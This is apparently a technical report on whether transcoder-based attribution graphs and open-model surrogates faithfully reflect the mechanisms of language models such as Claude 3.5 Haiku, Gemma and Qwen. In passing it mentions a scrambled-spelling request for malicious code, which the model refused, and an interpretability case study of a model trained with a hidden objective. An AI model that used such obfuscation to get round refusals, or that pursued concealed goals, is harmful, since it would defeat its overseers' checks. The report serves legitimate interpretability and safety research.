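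A full graph can have millions of edges. Researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder replacement model to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

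The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote features for saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital, which also promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step. All of this describes the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original.

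### Swapping Texas for California

To test the hypothesis, the researchers intervened on the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoder's features determined which directions in the activations to change. The researchers changed a feature's activation, used its decoder vectors to calculate the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers, and put those outputs into the original model. The model's own later layers then produced the answer.

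The researchers first inhibited each group of features. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model produced something other than a capital.

For the swap, they ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and found the features active for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

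If the original model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, changing its representation of the state should not have made it output the capital of California. The result is therefore evidence that the original model uses a step that depends on the state. Because the original model produced the answer, this evidence does not require the replacement model to be accurate elsewhere.

How much the model normally relies on that step is less certain. A strong artificial signal for California might produce "Sacramento" even if the Texas signal usually contributes little to "Austin". The inhibition tests help, but they were also strong interventions, because the researchers set activations to negative multiples of their normal values. In the example with invented numbers, setting the Texas features to zero would lower the input from 5 to 3, while reversing their sign would lower it to 1.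 Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to overcompensate like this to change an answer, and they suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partially. Some swaps needed even larger changes, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state.

Some effects on other features are also guaranteed. In the invented example, if the other inputs stay fixed, removing the Texas contribution must lower the input to the "Austin" feature by exactly 2, because the edge was calculated that way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call direct effects between features "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. Tests are informative about effects further along, after the original model's own layers have processed the change. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final answer, which these guarantees do not cover.

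### A sum with two pathways

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. In the last-digit pathway, some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote answers ending in 5, like entries in a small lookup table. The other pathways narrow the answer to roughly 92, which combines with the last digit to give 95. The last-digit pathway resembles the table of 100 sums from the start of this report, but the whole mechanism is neither that table nor the counting program.

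The suppression experiments support separate pathways for last digit and size, but the graph did not predict the model's exact answers. Suppressing features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit pathway and left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91. If the model had used the remaining digit twice, that would explain the 8 in the first answer, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 1 in the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

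The researchers could also check the labels of addition features by testing each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that labels based on ordinary text were often wrong. For example, they had labeled the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Similar mistakes are harder to detect for a concept like a harmful request, because nobody can list every case.

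### Testing whole graphs

Individual interventions test only the parts of a graph that researchers choose. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how much influence each feature should have on every later one. They took the absolute value of each edge, scaled the inputs to each node so that they summed to 1, multiplied the results along each path and added up all the paths. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

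B = A + A² + A³ + …

They then set each feature to zero in the original model and measured the change in later features. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This statistic compares rankings, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. Part of the agreement may be automatic, since direct effects are nearly forced.

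A more demanding test applied the same small changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared how later activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at that layer came from the direction of the shifts, and their sizes were about right.

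The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes could become very wrong, possibly because the local model keeps its normalization denominators fixed. A graph is therefore better evidence for a single step than for a long chain. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately, but they were less mechanistically faithful in this test, doing slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

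Two further scores measure how much of a graph passes through error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Suppose an answer depends on one feature, which depends on one token, and error nodes supply a fifth of the input at each step. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

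For an example prompt about patent examiners, who are available for interviews by telephone, the 18-layer model's graphs had these scores:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Neither score compares the graph with how the original model responds to an intervention. A transcoder that reconstructed every MLP output perfectly would leave no error nodes and would score 1 on both, even if it computed those outputs through different steps than the original.

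### What attention and error nodes hide

Freezing attention keeps the graph linear, but the graph then cannot explain why the model attended to one token instead of another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the important step, in which the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

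A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. The graph connects the answer "B" to features that mark B as the correct option, but not to the reasoning that led to 1945. The interventions also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not show how attention would have changed.

Error nodes can hide just as much. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features for refusal but not what activated them. A transcoder is likely to reconstruct such text badly because it is far from the training distribution. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual inputs like these.

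Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Researchers found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The graph for the Jordan question alone would not have shown the suppression.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases, including one involving a model trained to have a hidden objective, are successes. These cases show that particular mechanisms exist on particular prompts, but not how common those mechanisms are.

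### Fidelity in open models

Other researchers have since trained transcoders for models with public weights, but their fidelity figures measure different things. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that patching a transcoder into a model raised its text-prediction loss by between 0.4% and 1.5%. This test is much easier than replacing every MLP at once, because the rest of the original model stays in place.

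In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores for the patent prompt, but the models and prompts were different, and one of their prompts, which asks for the opposite of "large", may need fewer steps. The scores also do not measure how often a full replacement model would give the original's answer.

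The highest agreement comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied how four Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. On 150 prompts per model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 97.3% to 98.7% of the time. The prompts had a fixed format, and in one of the three tasks the model only had to choose among "add", "update", "delete" and "none". Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose tokens the original was unsure about. Mao and colleagues also do not make clear whether their replacement model included error terms, which would make close agreement automatic.

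| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Same top token, every MLP replaced, uncertain tokens from varied text | About 50% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Rise in prediction loss with a transcoder patched in | 0.4–1.5% |
| Draye and colleagues | Replacement score of attribution graphs | About 0.8 |
| Mao and colleagues | Same top token, prompts in a fixed format | 97.3–98.7% |

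It would be a mistake to read the rows as progress from 50% to 98%.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, looking for features that correspond to something in the original. They found that many features were close copies of single neurons in the original MLP. In the later layers of most of these models, the copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations, although they were usually a small fraction of the features.

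They then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. Each has a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives how much each output changes for a small change in each input. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the two matrices had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would mean they were identical apart from scale. The features that copied neurons gave the same 0.3 by themselves, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. So a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs fairly well while responding quite differently to small changes in its input. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.8, but they measured selected changes passing through a whole layer of a different model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

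Most features that did not copy neurons also depended on the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with about a million features, on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders differed only in their starting weights, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. When the same original can produce either set, a feature that appears in just one of them is weak evidence about the original. A readable feature is not necessarily better evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes related networks whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

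Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a simpler surrogate, made from the original's most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Without the correction, the neurons were worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs and at matching the original's next-token probabilities, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. With the correction, they still reconstructed the outputs less accurately, but a model running on them matched the probabilities more closely. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

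Transcoder features can still have a causal role. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of features that copied certain neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured slopes rather than responses to larger interventions, and leave open whether the other features represent something real in the original. Their preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders suggest that links across layers are less faithful than links within one. Other researchers have constructed small cases in which a transcoder gets the mechanism wrong.

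*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts in a model's MLP weights, to alter a single fact in the original model, then tests the transcoder made before the edit. On prompts that called for the altered fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither score changed much. The drop in replacement score thus located the change, which someone checking only completeness might have missed. But the old transcoder could not explain the new computation, and training it further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score. A transcoder made before a model's last round of training may therefore be least reliable for whatever that training changed.

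## Transcoders that compute differently from the original

Nobody knows a large language model's mechanism well enough to check a transcoder against it. Researchers can instead build a small network whose mechanism they know and train a transcoder on it, as psychologists test their models on simulated animals. In two such tests, the transcoders reproduced the network's outputs but computed them differently.

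### A feature that memorises one input

Olah used a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, with two neurons:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For an input of 0.4, the first neuron gives 0.4 and the second gives 0. For −0.4, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a sparsity penalty recovered these neurons almost exactly.

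Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that in one experiment it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature for p itself, although the original treats p like any other input. A simple feature of this type is

output = p × ReLU(p·x − 2)

where p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. At p the sum is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is correct. A small change to x₁ exposes the difference:

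| First three inputs | Original's output | Memorising feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

Someone reading this transcoder would conclude that the second and third outputs depend on the first input, which is false.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising because the original's method needs three active features at p, while memorising needs only one. If each active feature adds λ to the penalty and p makes up a share r of the training data, memorising lowers the average penalty by about 2λr. Olah varied the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition and found that their product controlled whether memorising features formed, which fits this estimate.

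The ordinary features then have to stay off at p, or they would add the answer a second time. Olah found that they had rotated to do this. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) gives the right answer when x₁ is positive and the other two are zero, but gives 0 at p. It is wrong when x₁ and x₂ are both active, though such inputs may be rare. The memorising feature also seldom causes errors elsewhere. If each number is non-zero a tenth of the time, the first three add up to more than 2 in about one in 48,000 ordinary inputs. The average reconstruction error therefore hardly changes.

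Olah points out that language models very likely memorise some of their training data, so a faithful transcoder should have features for it. But a transcoder may learn such a feature even if the original model has none, so the feature alone is weak evidence that the original memorised the data. A better test would be to alter the repeated text slightly and compare how the transcoder and the original respond.

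### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Changing x₁ tests the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes. For the first three numbers at p, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while all nine entries of the memorising feature's Jacobian are 1. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is only 0.58, although the outputs at p are identical.

Olah therefore tried adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

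|J_MLP − J_transcoder|²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing whole Jacobians for a real model would take an enormous amount of compute, so Olah multiplies the difference between the Jacobians by a random vector v and squares the length of the result. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, two of the eight possible vectors give 12 in the example and the other six give 4, so the average is again 6.

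With this penalty, called Jacobian matching, the transcoder no longer memorised p, although its ordinary features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

Comparing Jacobians has an advantage over comparing weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights changes the weights but not what the neuron does, so the Jacobian stays the same. However, two layers that compute the same function everywhere also have the same Jacobian everywhere, even if they compute it in different steps. Jacobian matching works in this example because the memorising feature gives wrong answers close to p.

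A transcoder can also learn to exploit the sparsity penalty. Olah saw features with large weights and very negative biases. They were barely active, so they incurred little penalty, but they still contributed large slopes. The tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, reduced this problem.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a language model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing. A good transcoder should leave out the by-products. Some of the mismatch Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B could be harmless for this reason, but nobody knows how much.

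Another option is to change the surrogate's form. A transcoder feature always writes along one fixed direction, so a single feature cannot make three outputs respond independently to three inputs. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace features with matrices that switch on under learned conditions and transform the whole input. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the matrices matched the original's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units did. The transcoders' match also got worse as they grew larger. The work is preliminary, and it was not always clear what a given matrix was for.

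The table-like features that Ameisen and colleagues found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 may also result from the transcoder's form. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For instance, attribution graphs of addition do not show the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models. Each transcoder feature adds a fixed vector when its condition holds, so a transcoder has to represent a rotation as a long list of cases. The helix was not found in Haiku itself, so Haiku may still use a table, but the transcoder would probably have shown one even if Haiku did not.

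### A two-step network that becomes a lookup table

The absolute-value network has only one layer. Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

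e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1, and if a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which is positive only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

All the values stay in the residual stream, each in its own direction. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly but never used a second-layer feature.

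Instead, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four detected that a pair was equal and cancelled that pair's intermediate values. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered the two steps. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h.

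An intervention separates the mechanisms. Take a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e and g are both 1, and then set e to 0 after the first layer has run:

| Model | i normally | i after setting e to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| One transcoder per layer | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1 | 1 |

The cross-layer transcoder has already produced its output for the second layer, so the intermediate value no longer affects that output. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network.

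### Why training favours the shortcut

The shortcut comes from the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. If N separate features each write a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths add up to N. For 16 layers, the total is 4 with the single feature and 16 with separate features.

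The tanh function further reduces the penalty on the shortcut. If a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76, then a feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96, while four separate features have a total penalty of 3.05. Transcoders that instead limit the number of active features don't penalise extra decoder vectors at all. The training objective therefore favours computing a late result early whenever that reconstructs the outputs equally well.

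A lookup table can become very large. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need 1,024 entries for the true cases, while the original's method would need only 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The sparsity penalty does not limit the table's size, because it applies only to active features and a table needs only a few entries active at a time. The limit is the total number of features, and large transcoders have millions. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their network has few inputs and that tables may be infeasible for more complex computations.

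They looked for signs of the same shortcut in real language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, averaging about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer.

One comparison in Gemma 2 2B measured how much the features up to each layer contributed to the model's top answer on several dozen prompts. The total grew roughly evenly with depth when per-layer transcoders were used, but with a cross-layer transcoder almost all of it came from the first two layers. The two surrogates came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of this result. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, but a count of active features is only indirect evidence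 of a missing step.

Common scores may not reveal the problem. Lindsey, Ameisen and their co-authors found that cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. A transcoder can raise this score by skipping steps, because error nodes lower it at every step. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds performed very similarly when they replaced MLPs, so accuracy would not have shown which was closer to the original's mechanism.

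### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a real behaviour. Lange and colleagues asked how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of software.

The per-layer transcoders had two groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, Gemma applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

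The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its features for "sell" connected mostly to features in the first two layers, which were active on particular tokens or on almost any text. This would suggest that Gemma has memorised the sequence and looks up the next word.

The verb-list features responded where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features made Gemma continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. Gemma cannot have memorised the invented text, so the model evidently contains something general that can affect the form of a verb. The test doesn't show how much this contributes to "sell" in the real licence, which Gemma could have memorised.

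Lange and colleagues say nobody knows which account is correct. The cross-layer transcoder may show a real lookup table, and the per-layer ones may have added an intermediate step that the original doesn't use. Olah's experiment adds a reason for caution about the memorisation account, because a sparse transcoder may by itself memorise an input that appears many times in the training data, as the licence does.

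In an online discussion, one reader suggested that the cross-layer transcoder had missed a feature in this case. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions. Lange also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest for them. This result is unexplained and fits neither account well.

### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

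The same discussion raised a more basic disagreement about whether a difference in mechanism matters in itself. One reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions off-distribution. This reader asked for inputs on which the XOR network and its cross-layer transcoder give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Another asked whether it matters that a surrogate uses one layer if a single layer can compute the same function.

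Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Lange also argued that no one-layer surrogate could be faithful to the XOR network, because the network computes its answer in two steps and a transcoder is meant to show how the original solved the task.

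A simplified lookup table illustrates the disagreement. It has one feature for each true combination, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) for the case above, and adds up the four results. Its final answer matches the original's for every input between −1 and 1, including all the fractions that neither model saw in training. The two differ only outside that range. For example, when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original computes e = 2 and i = 1, while the table gives 0.

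On the reader's view, the table is a satisfactory explanation for anyone who will only use inputs between −1 and 1, while Lange's view is that it is wrong even there. The disagreement matters in practice if someone modifies the original. Removing the neuron that computes e would change the original's answer for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, and this change could not be predicted from the table. The reader could count such a modification as another off-distribution test, because it gives the second layer a combination of values it never normally receives. If internal changes count as inputs, the two views agree about the XOR network, but they still disagree about cases where no test anyone cares about would distinguish two mechanisms.

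Better predictions do not guarantee better causal faithfulness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested transcoders for GPT-2 small on data unlike their training data. On an adversarial dataset, fine-tuning the transcoder reduced its effect on the model's prediction loss from 0.047 to 0.011, but also reduced its causal faithfulness score from 0.735 to 0.579. The paper's method, which adjusts the decoder vectors to suit the new data without further training, did better on both measures.

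### Matching the original after every layer

Olah argues that divergence should be limited because each transcoder has to reproduce the original's residual stream after a single non-linear step. This leaves it little room to use a different procedure, just as a sorting algorithm would have little room if its memory had to match another algorithm's after every step.

The XOR network shows that the argument depends on where each step gets its input. The cross-layer transcoder matched the original after both layers on all 16 inputs, but it calculated the second layer's output directly from a, b, c and d. A sorting program could similarly compute all the later memory states from the initial list and display them in order. To match the original's mechanism, it would also have to compute each state from the one before it.

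Per-layer transcoders have less freedom, because the second one reads the residual stream only after the first layer has run. But that stream still contains the original inputs a, b, c and d alongside e, f, g and h. The second transcoder could also have built its table from those inputs, though it happened to learn the right step. In the absolute-value network, even a transcoder for a single layer produced a feature the original lacked.

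Transcoders trained on more realistic originals can also match the outputs closely and still miss much of the mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders on a model designed to have a known, sparse set of components. The reconstruction error was only 1%, but the vectors that the transcoder's features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct activations instead of a layer's computation, scored lower, at 0.465.

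Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dense student networks to copy one 10,240-neuron MLP in Gemma 3 4B. The students had the same design as the MLP and were trained without a sparsity penalty that might encourage shortcuts.

| Neurons in the student | Original neurons with a close match in the student |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The smallest student had almost none of the original's neurons but still reproduced most of what they did, leaving only 15.2% of the variation in the MLP's outputs unexplained. The largest student left 2.3% unexplained.

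### Attempts to keep the steps

Lange and colleagues proposed penalizing each decoder vector of a cross-layer feature separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would scale roughly with N instead of √N. Hansen tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The change also made training harder to tune. This was an informal experiment on one family of models, but it suggests that the √N scaling is not the only cause of the uneven distribution.

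Another proposal is to let features write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and prevent the longest jumps. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and the limit would split features that really persist across more than five layers.

Some evidence suggests that long-range links are the weak point. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature resembled a neuron in the original, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. However, a feature that the original itself spreads over neurons in several layers would also resemble no single neuron and write to many layers. To tell these cases apart, Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between the layers in the original. The behaviour should survive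 if the later layer only repeats the feature, and break if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also started a per-layer transcoder's features from the directions of the original's neurons instead of from random ones. Training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose encoder vectors resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Both transcoders reached the same loss, so comparing their losses could not have shown which was closer to the original's mechanism.

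*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the original model's own weights into components, instead of training a separate layer, and runs the model with some of them switched off. The prediction loss was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the method chose which components to keep, compared with 2.71 for the original. The paper then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging choices. The decomposed model held up fairly well against about 20 steps of this search but not against 160, and the paper leaves open how much robustness mechanistic faithfulness requires.

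## An open model standing in for a closed one

Training a transcoder requires recording a model's activations, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. They often study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and assume that their findings also hold for the closed one. A few outsiders now have more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, which gives six people limited access for four months.

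Unlike the surrogates in earlier sections, an open model is not fitted to the original. The internals of Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, do not depend on what happens inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They are evidence about GPT-4o only because Alibaba and OpenAI trained similar networks on similar text, which may have produced similar mechanisms.

Chlenski and colleagues measured the similarity between eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families. They could examine the internals of four Qwen models and a small Llama, but could query the other six only for log-probabilities. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because log-probabilities are not available for them.

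### Four measures of agreement

The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. A model's log-odds show which answer it favours and how strongly:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

The model's last layer produces a vector z, and the log-odds equal z · v, where v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". An outsider can therefore use the log-odds to measure how far z lies along v without seeing z.

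Chlenski and colleagues then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in the log-odds:

Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

The models were compared by r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's scores are an exact linear function of the other's. In the formulas below, S is the surrogate, O is the original and α is a model's attention to each sentence.

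| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_O) | The two models' answers and how strongly they favour them |
| Attribution fidelity | r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_O) | The effect of deleting each sentence |
| Mechanistic fidelity | For attention, r²(α_S, α_O) | The same internal measurement in both models |
| Cross-level fidelity | For attention, r²(α_S, Δℓ_O) | The surrogate's internals with the original's responses |

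An outsider can calculate all of these for a closed original except mechanistic fidelity, which needs the internals of both models. The median results on BoolQ were:

| What the researchers compared | Pairs | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All 55 | 0.72 |
| Attributions | All 55 | 0.45 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 10 open pairs | 0.90 |
| One model's attention with another's attributions | Open model with any other | 0.002 |

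Random variation explains little of the gap between 0.45 and 1. Some of the closed models gave slightly different scores when rerun, but every pair could still have reached at least 0.91 despite this noise. Part of the 0.45 does not depend on what the sentences say, since deleting the question moves most models away from their answers. For sentences in the passage alone, the median was 0.40, against about 0.02 when the researchers shuffled attributions among comparable sentences, so the models agreed to some extent about which evidence mattered. They agreed much less about single words, with a median of 0.17.

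Rewording the instructions gave a similar result on a harder task, judging whether a statement follows from a text. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the shifts that rewording caused in their log-odds had an r² of at most 0.10. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because each shift was a difference between scores that vary from run to run.

### Why attention agrees but predicts little

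When someone deletes a sentence, z changes by some vector Δz. The attribution depends on the size of that change and on its direction:

Δℓ = |Δz| × |v| × cos(Δz, v)

Suppose deleting a sentence changes z by 5 units in each of two models, and v has length 1 in both. If the cosine is 0.4 in the first model, its log-odds fall by 2. If the cosine is −0.1 in the second, its log-odds rise by 0.5. The sentence moved both representations equally far, but it supported "true" in the first model and "false" in the second.

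The five open models agreed fairly well on the size of the change (0.84) but poorly on its cosine with v (0.20). Attention is even less informative about direction. An attention weight sets how much a head passes on from a token, but not what it passes on or how later layers use it. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a sentence supports "true" or "false".

Attention might still show how much a sentence matters. For sentences in the passage, average attention in one model accounted for about 14% of the variation in the absolute size of another model's attributions. How far z moved when a sentence was deleted accounted for 43%. Across the whole prompt, this figure was only 11%, because deleting part of the instructions moved z a long way but hardly changed the answer.

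Disagreement about direction does not fully explain why attributions differ. On passage sentences, the open models' attributions agreed better (0.39) than their cosines did (0.14). One likely reason is that a sentence with almost no effect counts as much as any other in the cosine comparison but has little influence on the r² for attributions.

Matching attention is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as results from the smallest Qwen model illustrate. It attended to the same parts of the prompt as the larger Qwen models, but its predictions and attributions were unlike those of the other models. If attention matches about as often when two models respond to different evidence as when they respond to the same evidence, a match has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same applies to any internal measurement that agrees across models regardless of what drives their answers.

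### Holding the correct answer fixed

The models agree more on predictions than on attributions partly because the researchers pooled questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false". Suppose two models have average log-odds of 4 on the "true" questions and −4 on the "false" ones. Within each group, each model's scores vary with a variance of 1, independently of the other's. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the correlation is 16 ÷ 17, so r² is 0.89, even though the models do not agree at all about which "true" cases are clearer. Pooling raises the correlation between attributions much less, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes the group average.

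Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap narrowed for questions whose answer was "true" and disappeared for the others. It reversed when the comparison also required both models to be right. That requirement keeps only log-odds with the correct sign, which may itself lower prediction fidelity, so the researchers treat it as a diagnostic.

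Much of the pooled agreement on predictions came from both models getting easy questions right, but their moderate agreement about evidence did not depend on this. It would therefore be misleading to say that the models agree on answers but not on reasons. In an earlier abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions necessary for mechanistic findings to carry over. That may be true of the answers, but the last two rows show that models can agree fairly well about which sentences matter while differing in how confident they are. Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since it ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity did.

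### A transcoder applied to a changed model

A fine-tuned model has much more in common with the model it came from than GPT-4o has with Qwen. An investigator might therefore reuse a transcoder trained before the fine-tuning. That transcoder would be the same whatever the fine-tuning did, so its features alone are not evidence of what changed. The evidence has to come from where the transcoder fails on the new model.

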